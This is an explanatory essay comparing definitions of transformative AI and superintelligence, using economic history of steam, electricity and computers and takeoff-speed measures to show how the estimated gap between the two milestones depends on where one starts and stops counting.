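# Transformative AI, superintelligence and the time between them

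## What "transformative AI" and "superintelligence" mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. One would judge whether an AI system is superintelligent by examining the system itself, but whether it is transformative by examining its effects on incomes, jobs, the pace of science and the power of states. Estimates of the time between the two milestones range from months to decades, partly because people disagree about how AI will develop and partly because they choose different start and end points.

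### Karnofsky's two definitions

The standard definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that planned to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Open Philanthropy judges a cause partly by its importance, meaning how many people it affects and how deeply. As a benchmark for the highest importance, Karnofsky took the most significant developments in history and asked whether anything in a given field could compare. He expected the answer to be no for most causes, but he saw a serious possibility that AI could compare with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, both of which, in his view, changed civilisation fundamentally and permanently.

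Karnofsky roughly defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgement, and added a more detailed definition under which AI is transformative if it passes any one of three tests.

AI systems meet the science test if they could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology that becomes the main driver of a transition of the required size. They must be able to do this unaided, even if scientists would in practice work with them, which Karnofsky thought might well be faster.

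To pass the jobs test, AI must be able to perform the tasks that, in 2016, made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of world wages. It must do so unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Because the year is fixed, occupations that appear after 2016 do not raise the threshold.

The AI-technology test covers transitions driven by technologies built around AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, rather than by things AI invents, as in the science test.

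Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. If AI could do most of the work of 2016 at the same cost as human workers, but governments forbade employers to use it, it would pass the jobs test without causing a transition. Conversely, if AI too limited to work without human scientists helped them find a new energy source that transformed the economy, AI would have helped cause the transition even though no AI system had passed any of the tests.

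### A deliberately looser term

Karnofsky compared the new term with three existing ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a program or set of programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. High-level machine intelligence is AI that can do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human".

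Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to outperform humans in "virtually all domains", which excludes a chess program that no human can beat. The phrase "greatly exceeds" also excludes a system that is only slightly better than the best specialists in every field. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) still uses Bostrom's wording for superintelligence, but it defines AGI as having the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a lower standard than the glossary's. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, a much higher standard than outperforming any one person.

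Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to be, for the most part, a less restrictive term than "superintelligence", "AGI" or "high-level machine intelligence". A system that met any of those three definitions would probably also pass the jobs test. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy post, he noted that a machine with every ability of a human worker would fail the test if it cost far more than the worker, but he thought this discrepancy was minor because computing costs tend to fall.

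The reverse is not true, because AI might change the world through a handful of domains while lacking many human abilities. Karnofsky imagined systems that read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments to test them, and so speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. He also imagined systems that accelerate a few important sciences but are of little use elsewhere. He was less sure about a leap in surveillance, made possible by machines that interpret what cameras and microphones collect. He said that whether this counted as transformative would depend on how it played out.

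Part of the first example has since happened. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and systems that run tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for drugs. But Karnofsky's example requires science as a whole to speed up, which a list of achievements does not measure.

Karnofsky gave two reasons for defining transformative AI so broadly. The first was that AI with uneven abilities could bring benefits and risks that differ from those of superintelligence but still deserve attention. The second was his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036), which relied on there being many routes to it, some of which don't require machines to reproduce most of what a human brain does. A definition that allows more routes is likely to be met sooner, so a forecast for transformative AI should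 fall earlier than one for superintelligence, even if the two forecasters agree on every technical question.

Some later writers have defined transformative AI more loosely than Karnofsky did. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, requires only significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks. Its examples of transformation without AGI or superintelligence are large enough by any standard. They include a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its rivals and entrench itself, and a malicious actor who uses it to make a virus that kills nearly everyone. The drawback of such a loose definition is that it might also cover changes as small as those brought by the motor car.

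### How large a change

In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, taking it to mean something smaller than Open Philanthropy intended. He suspected that talk of a "4th industrial revolution" was partly to blame, because the phrase sounds like Karnofsky's definition but usually refers to something much smaller.

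Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to show how large a change "transformative" is meant to describe. The change that followed the first industrial revolution dwarfs everything else on the charts, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars, and what are popularly called the second and third industrial revolutions. The agricultural revolution is missing because most of it happened before anyone kept records. By this standard, a general-purpose technology such as electricity can affect every part of an economy and still not be transformative.

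A footnote to the same post matters more for dating the milestone. In it, Muehlhauser says that developments in AI might more or less lock in an impact of this size within a few decades, though he does not necessarily expect people to feel it by then. He compares this to 1810, when the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may already have been all but guaranteed although most of them still lay ahead. An observer in 1810 who waited to see the effects in ordinary lives before declaring a revolution would have been decades late.

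Transformative AI therefore has two possible dates, one when the outcome becomes hard to avoid and one when people live through it. The earlier date is the useful one for anyone who hopes to influence the outcome, but it is harder to observe, because calling something already inevitable is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Muehlhauser is right to say "may" even about 1810, with two centuries of hindsight.

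### Ability and effect

AGI and superintelligence are defined by capability, meaning what an AI system can do, while transformative AI is defined by impact, meaning what has changed in the world because of the system. Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, a reference page for AI safety researchers, makes this distinction.

Hendrycks and colleagues built a test for AGI that measures only capability. It divides human cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%, and its GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues state that the score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy.

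Karnofsky's detailed definition includes both kinds of test. An examiner could in principle determine whether a system meets the jobs test on the day it appears, by checking what it can do and what it costs. The science test and the AI-technology test can only be settled later, because each requires that a transition actually follow.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

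Surveys may not be a good measure of this lag. In 2023 the median AI researcher expected high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and the full automation of labour only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one place they say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, and in another they list the gap among the effects of how a question is framed. If framing accounts for much of the gap, it is poor evidence of how long the world takes to put a new ability to use. The survey also changed the meaning of "high-level machine intelligence". Its version requires machines to outperform humans at every task, while the older definition covered only most professions.

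Economists have begun to use "transformative AI" to name a capability. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek present papers from a 2025 conference whose participants had to assume such AI and work out the consequences. One description they offered was a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It means millions of systems that equal or surpass the brightest people in virtually all cognitive domains and work 10 to 100 times faster. Under the definition in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), machines must likewise do every economically valuable task better than humans. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, sets a lower bar, close to Karnofsky's jobs test. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), he would call AI transformative once it passes an economic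 version of the Turing test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

The length of the gap depends in large part on these choices. Measuring from a "country of geniuses" gives a short gap however research goes, because that is already close to superintelligence. Measuring from Mann's line leaves room for a long one. If transformative AI is dated from when its effects are as plain as those of industry, superintelligence could even arrive first, in a laboratory, before wages or life expectancy had changed. There may also be no single transition to date. Genewein and colleagues think that if progress keeps accelerating, a series of transformative changes is a more apt picture than a single step.

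The length of time between the milestones matters to anyone who plans to act during it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the interests of people now alive and concludes that, on many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. That plan requires an interval long enough for a pause, and people must be able to tell when they have entered it. Governments would have time to pass laws and amend those that failed if the gap lasted decades, but would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand if it lasted months. Sarma and colleagues report that in RAND's 2024 policy exercises on AGI, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

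## The comparison with steam, electricity and the industrial revolution

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by comparing it to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Economic historians have tried to measure how much particular inventions contributed to growth and how long their effects took to appear. Their results give a better idea of how large a change "transformative" implies and how long after its invention a technology can take to have that effect.

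### General-purpose technologies

Most formal theories of growth once treated technology as a single number, which economists estimated from the growth left over after accounting for workers and machines. In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a class of inventions they called general-purpose technologies, which spread to most sectors, keep getting better and cheaper, and make it easier to invent other things. *Economic Transformations* (2005), Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's study of growth over the last 10,000 years, defines them similarly, as technologies with much room for improvement that come to be widely used, serve many purposes and have many spillovers. Spillovers are effects on other technologies and industries, such as the new products that cheap electricity made possible.

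Steam power, electricity and computers are the standard examples, and some scholars accept no others since the industrial revolution. Others use longer lists. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) adapts a list of sixteen from the 2005 book, from the domestication of plants to the internet.

The same three economists, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, later defended the concept against its critics in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They identify a general-purpose technology by six features. It develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, it makes further inventions possible, and some of those inventions change economic, social or political structures. It also has many applications and no close substitutes, and it starts out crude. The historian Alexander Field had objected that the felt-tipped pen is "general-purpose"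 too. The economists reply that the pen doesn't qualify because it has many close substitutes. They admit that it can be unclear when a technology becomes general-purpose. The electronic computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but people can reasonably disagree about when it became one.

None of the six features is a rate of economic growth. Bekar and his co-authors left productivity out because they wanted to treat it as a possible consequence. In early theories, a new general-purpose technology brought a slowdown followed by a surge, but later theories require neither. Showing that AI belongs in this class therefore helps a good deal in predicting how widely people will use it, but very little in predicting how much richer it will make them, or when.

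### Three levels of transformation

By 2018 consultants were saying that AI was transforming finance and the White House was saying it was transforming American life, while Karnofsky was using the same word for a change on the scale of the invention of farming. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to clear up the confusion by looking at what past technological transformations had in common.

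They concluded that all of these transformations were practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo the change even if it had the will, knowledge and resources. Abolishing electricity now would very probably kill a catastrophic number of people, and nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. Transformations differ in how broad they are (how many parts of life they affect) and how extreme they are (how large the change is for its time).

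Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use these dimensions to define three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. The second level, "transformative AI", could irreversibly change most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Its main economic sign would be a widespread rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI could also cause change extreme enough to affect the long-run measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

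Only radically transformative AI matches Karnofsky's definition. The middle level shares the name of his term but is much easier to meet. Electricity would qualify, though Muehlhauser's charts show that it fell far short of the industrial revolution. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, already has the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. Since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by a technology's potential, one could argue that AI has already reached the middle level and that the interval before superintelligence has begun. That conclusion does not follow under Karnofsky's definition.

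Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone partly acknowledge a weakness in their scheme. The scheme treats breadth and extremity as rising together, although one can increase without the other. They place surveillance and swarms of armed drones on the lowest level, but they also mention the view that surveillance could produce a robust authoritarianism and that autonomous weapons could lead to an unprecedented conflict between great powers. Either outcome would be extreme and would affect more than policing or warfare. The level a technology reaches depends partly on how governments use it.

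Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes general-purpose technologies from revolutionary ones. He argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology. Such technologies usually bring broad economic, military and political change, but gradually and unevenly because of many frictions. AI could also become a revolutionary technology, and he thinks this likely if it ultimately replaces human labour in most domains. The closest historical parallels would then be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

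In Garfinkel's account, a revolution would come from AI replacing most human labour. If that were the only way it could happen, transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense would arrive at about the same time as AGI, and the only gap left would be the time from AGI to superintelligence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a radical transformation could come earlier, without any one system matching a human across the board. Separate AI services could together replace most current jobs, or AI systems could automate enough of science to speed it up dramatically. This allows a longer gap before superintelligence, because it would start from less capable machines.

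### How long steam, electricity and computers took

The best evidence on delays comes from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), he found that steam, electricity, and information and communications technology (ICT) all had big effects on productivity, but only after a delay, which was long for steam and electricity.

His estimates use growth accounting, a method for dividing economic growth among its immediate sources. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, begin with the equation

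Y = A · L^(1−α) · K^α

where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. A stands for total factor productivity, the growth that additional labour and capital do not explain. To estimate what one technology contributed, an economist adds two terms. One is the growth in that type of equipment per worker, multiplied by the equipment's share of national income. The other is the improvement in the technology itself, weighted by its importance in the economy.

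*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) shows why a fast-growing technology can have almost no effect on productivity growth at first. Between 1800 and 1830, the power of Britain's stationary steam engines grew by 3.9% a year per worker, but the engines accounted for only 0.4% of national income. Multiplying the two gives less than 0.02 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Between 1870 and 1910, steam power per worker grew at the same rate, but the engines' share of income was 2.2%, so they added about 0.09 points a year.

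Crafts and Woltjer bring together estimates for all three technologies. Those for steam include the railways.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1760–1830 | 0.014 |
| | 1830–1870 | 0.30 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity (United States) | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.14, or 0.37 with spillovers |
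| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 |
| ICT (United States) | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much of Britain's power as water until 1830. Early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a unit of steam power cost as much in 1830 as it had in 1800. Cornish tin mines, which paid high prices for coal, adopted high-pressure engines early in the 19th century, but textile mills could not use them profitably until engineers developed a better boiler in the 1840s. Crafts estimates that steam's major effect on productivity came about 80 years after Watt's engine.

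Electricity took about half as long. Thomas Edison began distributing power in New York in 1882, and the big effect on American productivity came some 40 years later, according to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), a summary of Crafts's research. Older factories used belts to carry power from a central engine to their machines. Replacing the belts with wires and motors saved some energy, but the larger gains came later, when firms gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines to suit the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

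Computers affected growth faster still. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts and Woltjer think the real puzzle is why this surprised anyone. The microchip dated only from 1959, and by the late 1980s ICT was already adding more to growth each year than steam or electricity ever had. Part of the difference comes from measurement, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality improvements. Crafts estimated in 2003 that this adjustment raised ICT's contribution by a little under 0.2 percentage points, too little to change the ranking.

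The length of a lag also depends on when one starts counting. Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, measured from the original invention to a substantial rise in productivity growth and found a long delay for steam, electricity and computers. AI has also been slow already if one dates it from the first neural networks rather than from the chatbots of the 2020s.

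### A new method of invention

Growth during the industrial revolution was slow in these accounts. According to the estimates that Crafts and Woltjer prefer, British output grew by 1.2% a year between 1760 and 1800, 1.6% between 1800 and 1830, and 2.3% between 1830 and 1860. Labour productivity grew by only 0.2% to 0.3% a year until 1830. Earlier historians had seen a sharp take-off, partly because they gave too much weight to the booming cotton industry. Large parts of the economy, such as domestic service, hardly changed.

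Although growth was slow and steam contributed almost nothing before 1830, Crafts argues that the period was revolutionary because people had discovered a "new method of invention". This did little for productivity at first, but it made technology advance faster over the long run. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes it as finding ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products. Crafts thinks AI could become the basis of a fourth industrial revolution because it may make research and development more productive.

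Baily and colleagues explain why this matters for growth by comparing three inventions. The light bulb raised productivity as workplaces adopted it. Once every workplace had one, the gain was permanent but the direct effect on growth was over. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and led to new products and new ways of organising factories. The compound microscope made research itself more efficient, and such inventions can raise the growth rate for as long as research continues. Baily and colleagues find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, though they warn that how quickly it will affect growth remains uncertain.

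Crafts's account somewhat supports dating transformative AI from a change in the pace of research, which might come decades before a change in wages. That change would also tend to shorten the time between transformative AI and superintelligence, because AI research is one of the fields that AI could speed up. But the last new method of invention took more than half a century to make much difference to British workers' productivity. Any case for a faster effect this time has to rest on what AI can do, such as carrying out research with little human help.

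### Growth of world output as a threshold

The phrase "as large as the industrial revolution" is hard to use in a forecast, so two researchers at Open Philanthropy tried to quantify it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra noted that growth in world output had risen roughly tenfold over the industrial revolution, from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. By analogy, she proposed calling AI transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, at 20% to 30% a year instead of 2% to 3%, assuming that people used it wherever it was profitable. In 2021 Tom Davidson used the top of that range, 30%, as the threshold for "explosive growth".

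Doubling times make these rates easier to compare. At an annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% and about 2.6 years at 30%. In 23 years, an economy growing at 30% a year would become more than 400 times as large.

The threshold requires a much more abrupt change than the industrial revolution, on which it is modelled. At the British growth rates given above, output grew about fivefold between 1760 and 1860. An economy growing at 30% a year would do the same in a little over six years. Cotra's tenfold figure matches the size of the historical acceleration, but that acceleration took some 150 years. If AI raised growth to 10% and kept it there, the world would change beyond recognition within a generation but still not meet the threshold.

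AI also could not reach the threshold by adding only as much to growth as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The largest contribution in Crafts and Woltjer's estimates is the 1.5 percentage points that ICT added to annual productivity growth in the United States around 2000. Raising annual growth in world output from 3% to 30% would take 27 points, eighteen times as much. The comparison is rough, since one figure is for American productivity and the other for world output, but the difference is too large for that to matter.

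In the growth equation, if α is one third and the number of workers stays the same, doubling the stock of machines multiplies output by 2^(1/3), a gain of only 26%, and each further doubling takes more investment. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, an economy could expand its labour force by building more machines. Doubling labour and capital together doubles output, and the proceeds could pay for the next doubling. That is why very high growth forecasts generally assume AI that replaces human labour, as Garfinkel's revolutionary technology would, rather than AI that only helps people work better.

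Some economists doubt that there will be an "economic singularity", in which productivity would grow without limit and human workers would become obsolete. Kishtainy reports that William Nordhaus devised empirical tests for whether one is approaching and found most of the conditions far from met. Kishtainy attributes this to how much of the economy is physical, since an AI that took it over would have to poach eggs, cut hair and comfort crying toddlers. This is a good reason to expect delay, but it is weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, because Nordhaus's data come from economies in which machines could not yet do most of the work.

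A threshold based on output also misses Convergence Analysis's examples of transformation, since an entrenched dictatorship might not affect growth and an engineered pandemic would reduce output. That is acceptable for someone who mainly wants to know when the economy will change, but the growth rate could reassure someone worried about losing control of the future until it was too late to prevent it.

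### How far the comparison holds

Karnofsky roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. As far as historians can tell, no single technology has ever brought about such a transition alone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that one invention caused either revolution, and think that clusters of technologies did so, perhaps together with other social factors. They do suggest that a single critical technology at least started each one, namely domesticated plants for the agricultural revolution and steam power for the industrial revolution. Crafts's figures make that hard to accept for steam, which added about a hundredth of a percentage point to yearly growth during the decades in question. He calls it "surely misconceived" to base an account of nineteenth-century British growth primarily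 on steam. Similarly, Crafts and Woltjer report that the sectors behind the four great clusters of inventions of the early twentieth century, including electricity and the internal combustion engine, produced only 38% of the growth in American total factor productivity between 1899 and 1941.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reasonably reply that AI is less like the steam engine than like a method that generates a cluster of technologies, such as machine translation, computer vision and robots that learn. If so, AI might bring about a transformation that steam could not. But it would then be hard to say which AI system was the transformative one, or what year it appeared.

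The lag fell from eighty years for steam to forty for electricity and fewer for computers, and people apply this part of the record to AI most often. It looks like a trend, and Crafts expects it to continue. In the University of Sussex summary he credits better science, more spending on research and more sophisticated capital markets, and adds that machine-learning systems are designed to improve themselves. Three cases from two countries are a weak basis for extrapolation, though, and the delays did not all have the same cause. Steam was slow mainly because engineers needed decades to build an efficient engine, and electricity largely because firms had to redesign their factories. AI that can do research should shorten the first kind of delay much more than the second, since faster research does not by itself retrain workers or rebuild factories.

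An AI company with enough money and computer chips could build a superintelligence without waiting for hospitals and factories to reorganise. So if we date transformative AI by its effects, long lags in adoption shorten the gap between transformative AI and superintelligence, although people usually cite such lags as a reason to expect a slow transition.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not think anyone can count on AI passing through the levels in order, with something like electrification coming first as a warning of something like the industrial revolution. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading, at least directly, to any broader transformation, and a sudden technical advance could have radical effects with no milder ones beforehand. Even when a milder stage does come first, the statistics may not show it. In 1830, more than sixty years after Watt's patent, an economist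 with perfect data on British productivity would have found almost no trace of the steam engine.

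## Where the gap begins and ends

In a hypothetical timeline, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2028 and work worth half of all wages in January 2030. It can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional by January 2031 and is superintelligent in January 2032, but world output starts growing on the scale of an industrial revolution only in January 2036. People who accept all these dates could still disagree by eight years about the length of the gap, because they might start counting at different points.

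| Start of the gap | Date | Years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | January 2028 | 4 |
| AI can do work worth half of all wages | January 2030 | 2 |
| AI can do all cognitive tasks | January 2031 | 1 |
| World output grows on the scale of an industrial revolution | January 2036 | −4 |

Published estimates differ in the same way. Some of them also stop before superintelligence, or measure something that makes no reference to it.

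### Counting between levels of ability

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, a transition now usually called "takeoff". *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives his three classes. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The length of a takeoff limits how people could respond to it. In the invented timeline, takeoff runs from 2031 to 2032, so it is moderate.

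This measure leaves out everything that AI does before it matches humans. In the timeline, AI would pass Karnofsky's jobs test in 2030 (if it cost no more than the workers), a year before Bostrom's measure begins. It is also hard to tell when AI reaches human level, because it does not acquire all human abilities at the same rate. One member of the reading group took Bostrom to mean that if an AI already read and calculated far faster than people, it would be superintelligent as soon as it matched their quality of thought. On that reading, the time from human level to superintelligence could be close to zero, even if AI had taken many years to reach human level.

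In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated the length of an earlier period, from when AI could "readily" automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so even a plumber's work includes some.

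"Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their systems and routines to the AI, and could finish adapting within a year if they made it a priority. Automating a task, rather than just performing it, also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does that task.

Davidson called the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to reach 5%, while at 50% AI might already have roughly transformative effects. He estimated that AI that did a fifth of workers' work could add about $10 trillion a year if people used it wherever it was profitable, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to workers.

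In the invented timeline, Davidson's takeoff lasts three years, from 2028 to 2031, if there are enough chips. It ends on the day Bostrom's begins. One forecaster could therefore say takeoff will last three years and another that it will last one, without disagreeing. Davidson focused on the earlier period because he thought the more important disagreement was about how long AI would take to go from having huge effects to matching humans.

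The length of the gap also depends on which tasks one counts. Davidson's simulation gave a median of 2.9 years for tasks in the economy as a whole, but 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. The research gap is longer partly because research may be easier to automate, so AI could reach 20% of research tasks well before it reached 20% of tasks in the whole economy, and the gap would start earlier.

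Davidson acknowledged that the percentage would be hard to measure in practice, that new tasks keep appearing, and that the answer depends on what the AI costs to run. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cautions that AI that "can" automate a job is clever enough to do it, but whether anyone uses it that way depends on companies adapting it to specific work. AI could therefore go from 20% to 100% on Davidson's scale while work in most offices changed little.

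The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides the path into smaller steps. The first is the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. People may still be needed then to choose experiments and interpret the results. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) takes over those decisions too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place the SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. This is close to what Bostrom called "crossover", the point after which a system's own work drives most of its improvement.

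The next step is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last step is superintelligence, which the project defines as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. This definition is more precise than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds", but it assumes a scale for comparing these leads, and most professions have none.

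TED-AI is a stricter standard than Davidson's 100%, which requires AI only to match a human professional. In the invented timeline, TED-AI would arrive between January 2031 and January 2032. The timeline gives no date for the automated coder. If a company built one in January 2029, the project's chain would take three years, and people outside the company might not know that it had started. The project has also changed its starting point, which in 2025 was a "superhuman coder" that had to be more efficient than the automated coder that later replaced it. The project's older and newer takeoff estimates therefore cover slightly different periods.

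A reader of the project's blog objected that the automated coder milestone depends on a hypothetical decision. No company has to choose between all its engineers and all its AI, so forecasters who disagreed about whether AI had reached the milestone could not settle the matter by watching what a company did. The same is true of the SAR. Companies make smaller choices, such as whether to replace an engineer who leaves, but these are only indirect evidence.

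Even with milestones this specific, the word "superintelligence" can cause confusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, by which he means AI that can fully automate AI research or even do all digital tasks. The AI Futures Project calls these milestones SAR and TED-AI and places them before superintelligence. Anyone who took the gap's start date from the project and its end date from Mowshowitz could therefore be comparing two forecasts of the same milestone.

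### Counting by effects on the world

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed judging the speed of takeoff by the growth of world output. Takeoff is slow if a four-year period in which output doubles ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Otherwise it is fast. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The world economy now takes more than twenty years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any world growth on record.

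Christiano's test concerns the order of two events and gives no length in years. An exchange in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how fast a slow takeoff can be. Suppose that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1 and AI output is x, the first one-year doubling starts when

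1 + 3x = 2(1 + x)

which gives x = 1. AI then produces as much as all humans do. Four years earlier it produced 1/81 as much, or little more than 1%. Over those four years total output rises from 1.01 to 2, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to make that a full doubling. The takeoff is therefore slow, although AI has gone from almost nothing to matching the whole human economy in four years.

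A slightly higher growth rate reverses the result. If AI output quadrupled every year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced half as much as humans. Total output would have grown by only about half over the previous four years, plus a little from ordinary growth, so the takeoff would be fast.

A slow takeoff does not mean a late one either. Astral Codex Ten points out that on a graph of the two kinds of takeoff, the line for the slow one is higher at every point. In a fast takeoff AI stays weak until a sudden jump, whereas in a slow one it is strong and changing the world years earlier.

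In the invented timeline, the result of Christiano's test depends entirely on economic growth from 2036 onward. Suppose annual growth rises from 3% to 30% in January 2036 and stays there for four years. Output nearly triples by 2040 without doubling in any single year, so the takeoff is slow. If output instead doubled during 2036, after years of ordinary growth, the takeoff would be fast. AI's abilities develop in the same way in both versions, and superintelligence has existed for four years before the test can distinguish them.

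Davidson considered a similar measure, the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. Statisticians could track this easily, but he noted that AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks kept the effect on output small or greatly delayed it. Power can also shift before output growth rises. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas, although growth in world output had barely begun to accelerate.

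Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, prefers to measure progress in physical technology. She finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" slippery, and thinks it is hard to explain how "super" an intelligence is without saying what it could achieve in the world. Her baseline is the average pace of progress over roughly the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year once AI could do all their scientists' intellectual work.

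Cotra describes three views of AI takeoff. On the classic fast view, AI that improves AI software becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Then centuries of progress happen in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback becomes strong only when AI also automates the physical side of its own production, such as making chips. Physical technology therefore speeds up earlier and more gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe hold the third view, that there will be no takeoff and automation will only make research modestly faster or prevent it from slowing down.

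Her measure is a rate, so converting it to a length of time requires a target amount of progress. At r years of progress per calendar year, a century of progress takes 100/r years. If technology in the invented timeline began advancing at 25 years per year in January 2032, it would complete a century of progress by January 2036, when output starts to surge. The rate is hard to measure because nobody has an index that combines progress in fields as different as batteries and spacecraft, and AI would probably not speed up every field equally.

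Physical technology may also give little warning of takeoff. In a footnote to the same essay, from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says that a graph of AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly during the years when, on the fast view, physical technology looks almost flat. She graphed physical technology instead because it better shows how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies. They could be surprised by a change that employees of those companies had seen coming for years.

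### When superintelligence comes first

The last row of the table gives a gap of minus four years, meaning that superintelligence arrives four years before AI has transformed the economy. This can happen because superintelligence is defined by what AI is able to do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects, and world output responds only after many organisations have put AI to work.

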